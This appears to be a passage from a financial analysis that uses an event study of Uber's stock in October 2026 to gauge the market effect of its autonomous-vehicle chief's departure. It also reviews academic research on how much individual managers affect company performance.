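Uber closed at $69.30 on 14 October. The closing prices for 13 and 15 October follow from percentage changes that finanzen.ch reported during the next day's trading in each case. Walen (2026), in *Uber Technologies’ (UBER) “Overweight” Rating Reiterated at Cantor Fitzgerald*, gives Uber a beta of 1.27. With that beta, and a set to zero, the calculation comes out as follows (each figure rounded separately):

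| | 14 October | 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's closing price | $69.30 | $71.28 |
| Uber's return (R) | −2.8% | +2.9% |
| S&P 500's return (Rm) | −1.1% | +0.3% |
| Expected return (a + b × Rm) | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| Abnormal return (AR) | −1.4% | +2.4% |

The market therefore accounts for about half of Uber's fall on 14 October. The other half, 1.4%, was worth roughly $2 billion, based on a company value of about $146 billion. But Uber's abnormal return the next day was larger and positive, so over the two days it did about 1% better than expected. Anyone who blames Maredia's exit for Wednesday's fall also has to explain Thursday's positive abnormal return.

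Even the first day's abnormal return depends on the beta and market index used to calculate it. With the slightly higher beta of 1.33 in MarketBeat's *Uber Technologies (NYSE:UBER) Stock Jumps 2.7%*, it is −1.3%. If Uber normally moved one for one with the Nasdaq composite, which contains more technology companies and fell 1.9% that day, it would be only −0.9%.

On 14 October, US shares had their worst day since July after inflation figures made investors expect higher interest rates, ABC News reported in *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). Oil prices also rose, and an index of airline shares fell 5.1%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Move Sharply Lower As Core Consumer Price Inflation Exceeds Estimates* (2026). Fuel costs affect Uber too, because its drivers buy petrol, and in November Khosrowshahi said that high fuel costs had held back growth. A market index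 captures only part of such an effect, because most companies in it depend much less on fuel.

The opening price could help to separate these causes, because investors had all night to consider Maredia's departure. finanzen.ch reported an opening price of $70.65 on 14 October, 0.9% below the previous close, which would mean that about two-thirds of the day's fall came after trading opened. But it gave the same opening price for 13 October, so one of the two may be a mistake.

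### Why a small effect would not be visible

Uber's share price often moves by 2% or more in a day. It rose 2.7% on 25 November, and by mid-morning on 4 November, the day of the company's quarterly results, it was up 4.1% from its opening price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.1% to $71.04 on Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026).

Suppose, for illustration, that Uber's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%. On a day with no important news, the shares would do at least 1.4% better or worse than expected nearly half the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5%, they would still do so on about a third of days. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, which requires an abnormal return of about 3.9% if the standard deviation is 2%. An event study could therefore detect the effect of Maredia's departure with any confidence only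 if investors thought it changed Uber's value by more than $5.7 billion.

Newspapers and financial websites rarely apply such a test. On 16 October the Swiss roads authority said that Uber had not applied for permission to run robotaxis in Zurich, which made a launch there in 2026 impossible. *Uber-Aktie leichter* (finanzen.ch, 2026) reported this alongside a 2% fall in the share price. The shares closed about 1.3% lower, a loss of almost $2 billion in market value. Zurich was one of the 15 cities in Uber's plan for the year, so the delay matters to that target, but a late start in one city can't plausibly explain a loss of that size. The share price had moved by at least as much on each of the two previous days.

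Investors do seem to react to robotaxi news when they think it is important. Uber's shares fell 4% on 8 September, and *Uber Falls 4% on Tesla Cybercab Threat as Slovenia Clears Full Self-Driving* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the fall to Tesla's progress with robotaxis. This is one journalist's explanation of a single day, though the fall was large enough to stand out. If that explanation is right, Tesla's progress worried investors far more than Maredia's departure did.

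An event study can't isolate the effect of the February exit of Uber's finance chief, Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah. Uber announced it together with a weak profit forecast, and the shares fell 6% before the market opened, Transport Topics reported. Most of that fall probably came from the forecast, but that day's prices can't show how much.

### What analysts said and insiders did

No analyst appears to have commented publicly on Maredia's exit. The investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald repeated its advice to buy Uber's shares, with a target price of $90. But Walen dates the bank's note to a Monday, which must be 12 October, the day before the announcement.

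In early November, BTIG cut its price target for Uber from $100 to $90, Needham from $109 to $100 and Rosenblatt from $100 to $95, all on the day of Uber's results or the day after. The timing suggests they were reacting to the results rather than to Maredia's departure three weeks earlier. The average target fell only from $103.11 in mid-October to $102.08 in late November, and some of that change may reflect a different mix of analysts, since MarketBeat counted 43 ratings the first time and 52 the second.

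The analysts' silence is consistent with robotaxis' tiny share of Uber's trips. Analysts base their price targets mostly on profits over the next year or two, and the robotaxi business is too small for Maredia's exit to change those targets. Some analysts may have discussed his exit in private notes to clients.

Two people who knew far more than the analysts had bought Uber shares about a month earlier. Andrew Macdonald, whose job included AV strategy, paid $5.3 million for 70,000 shares on 4 September, and Khosrowshahi paid $10 million for 141,000 on 10 September. They probably would not have bought if they had expected a damaging exit from an important division, but they may not yet have known that Maredia was leaving. They were also investing in the whole company, not just its robotaxi business, and they bought days after Uber announced its job cuts, when both had good reason to show confidence.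 By 25 November Macdonald's shares were worth about 12% less than he had paid.

### When another company hires a manager away

Researchers reduce the noise in individual share prices by averaging across many departures. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% for one company, the average over 100 unrelated departures has a standard deviation of 0.2%. An effect of 0.5%, too small to detect at Uber alone, then becomes measurable.

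Rachel Hayes and Scott Schaefer used this approach in *How Much Are Differences in Managerial Ability Worth?* (1999). They compared companies whose manager died suddenly with companies whose manager left to become chief executive, or take a similar post, at another company. Employers try to hire able people, whereas sudden death has much less to do with ability. If investors care about ability, they should react worse when another company hires a manager away than when a manager dies.

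In one study, shares fell by about 1.5% on average when a manager was hired away and rose by almost 4% after a sudden death. Some of the executives who died may have been founders or long-serving leaders whom their boards were reluctant to replace, so the rise doesn't mean they were incompetent. The study covered only a few dozen departures, so a handful of unusual companies could have shifted either average.

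Maredia's case resembles the first group, since Uber's spokesperson said he was leaving for a top-level post elsewhere. Uber's abnormal return of −1.4% on 14 October is close to the average that Hayes and Schaefer found. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because Uber's shares often move by that much and they recovered quickly.

The percentage is also hard to apply to the head of one division. For all of Uber, 1.5% would be about $2.2 billion, a very large loss for the departure of someone whose business supplied less than 0.1% of trips. It is more reasonable to apply the percentage to the value of that business. If, for illustration, investors thought robotaxis made up 10% of Uber's value, nearly all of it from future profits, a 1.5% loss on that part would be 0.15% of the company, or about $220 million. That is 11 cents a share, and Uber's price often moves by more than that within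 minutes.

### Do managers take their results with them?

Share prices reflect what investors expect. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied what managers actually change by following about 500 senior managers who had worked for at least two large US companies. Roughly half of them were neither chief executive nor finance chief at the first company, and many of that half ran a division, so the sample is more relevant to Maredia than most research on the subject.

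Bertrand and Schoar first accounted for lasting differences between companies, changes from year to year and features such as size. They then tested whether the same manager was associated with similar decisions at both companies. Some managers consistently invested more, made more acquisitions or borrowed more. Adding the managers' identities to the calculation explained about five percentage points more of the variation in companies' return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns).

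Bertrand and Schoar counted only managers who had spent at least three years at each company, to give them time to affect it. Maredia ran the autonomous business for about 17 months, roughly half that. They also measured the results of whole companies, where a division head's influence is hard to separate from the chief executive's.

Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce disputed the interpretation in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). A board that wants the company to borrow more may hire someone known for borrowing, so the change that follows may be the board's decision as much as the manager's. The researchers therefore looked at chief executives who had left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement, when the board had not set out to change course. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but the changes were unusually large after other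 departures, including dismissals.

For Uber, this means the company's reasons for choosing a successor matter more than the vacancy, and its choice of two insiders to handle the daily work points to continuity. The research is about chief executives, who have far more power to change a company's course than Maredia had, so the head of a division probably affects company-wide policy even less.

In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish records to compare how companies did when chief executives and other senior executives were in hospital. Profitability suffered when the chief executive was away, but they found no similar effect for other senior executives. Illness is a good test because companies don't choose when it happens. But a patient usually comes back, so colleagues can postpone a difficult negotiation until then, whereas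 Kejriwal and Emrich can't wait for Maredia to return. Most of the Danish companies were also small or medium-sized, so a senior executive there had a very different job from running a worldwide division.

All of these studies could miss serious damage inside a single division. If Maredia's exit delayed three city launches or caused Uber to lose a partner, the effect on company-wide profits would be too small to notice for years. To detect such damage, a researcher would need the division's revenue, costs and contract renewals from before and after he left, which Uber doesn't publish.
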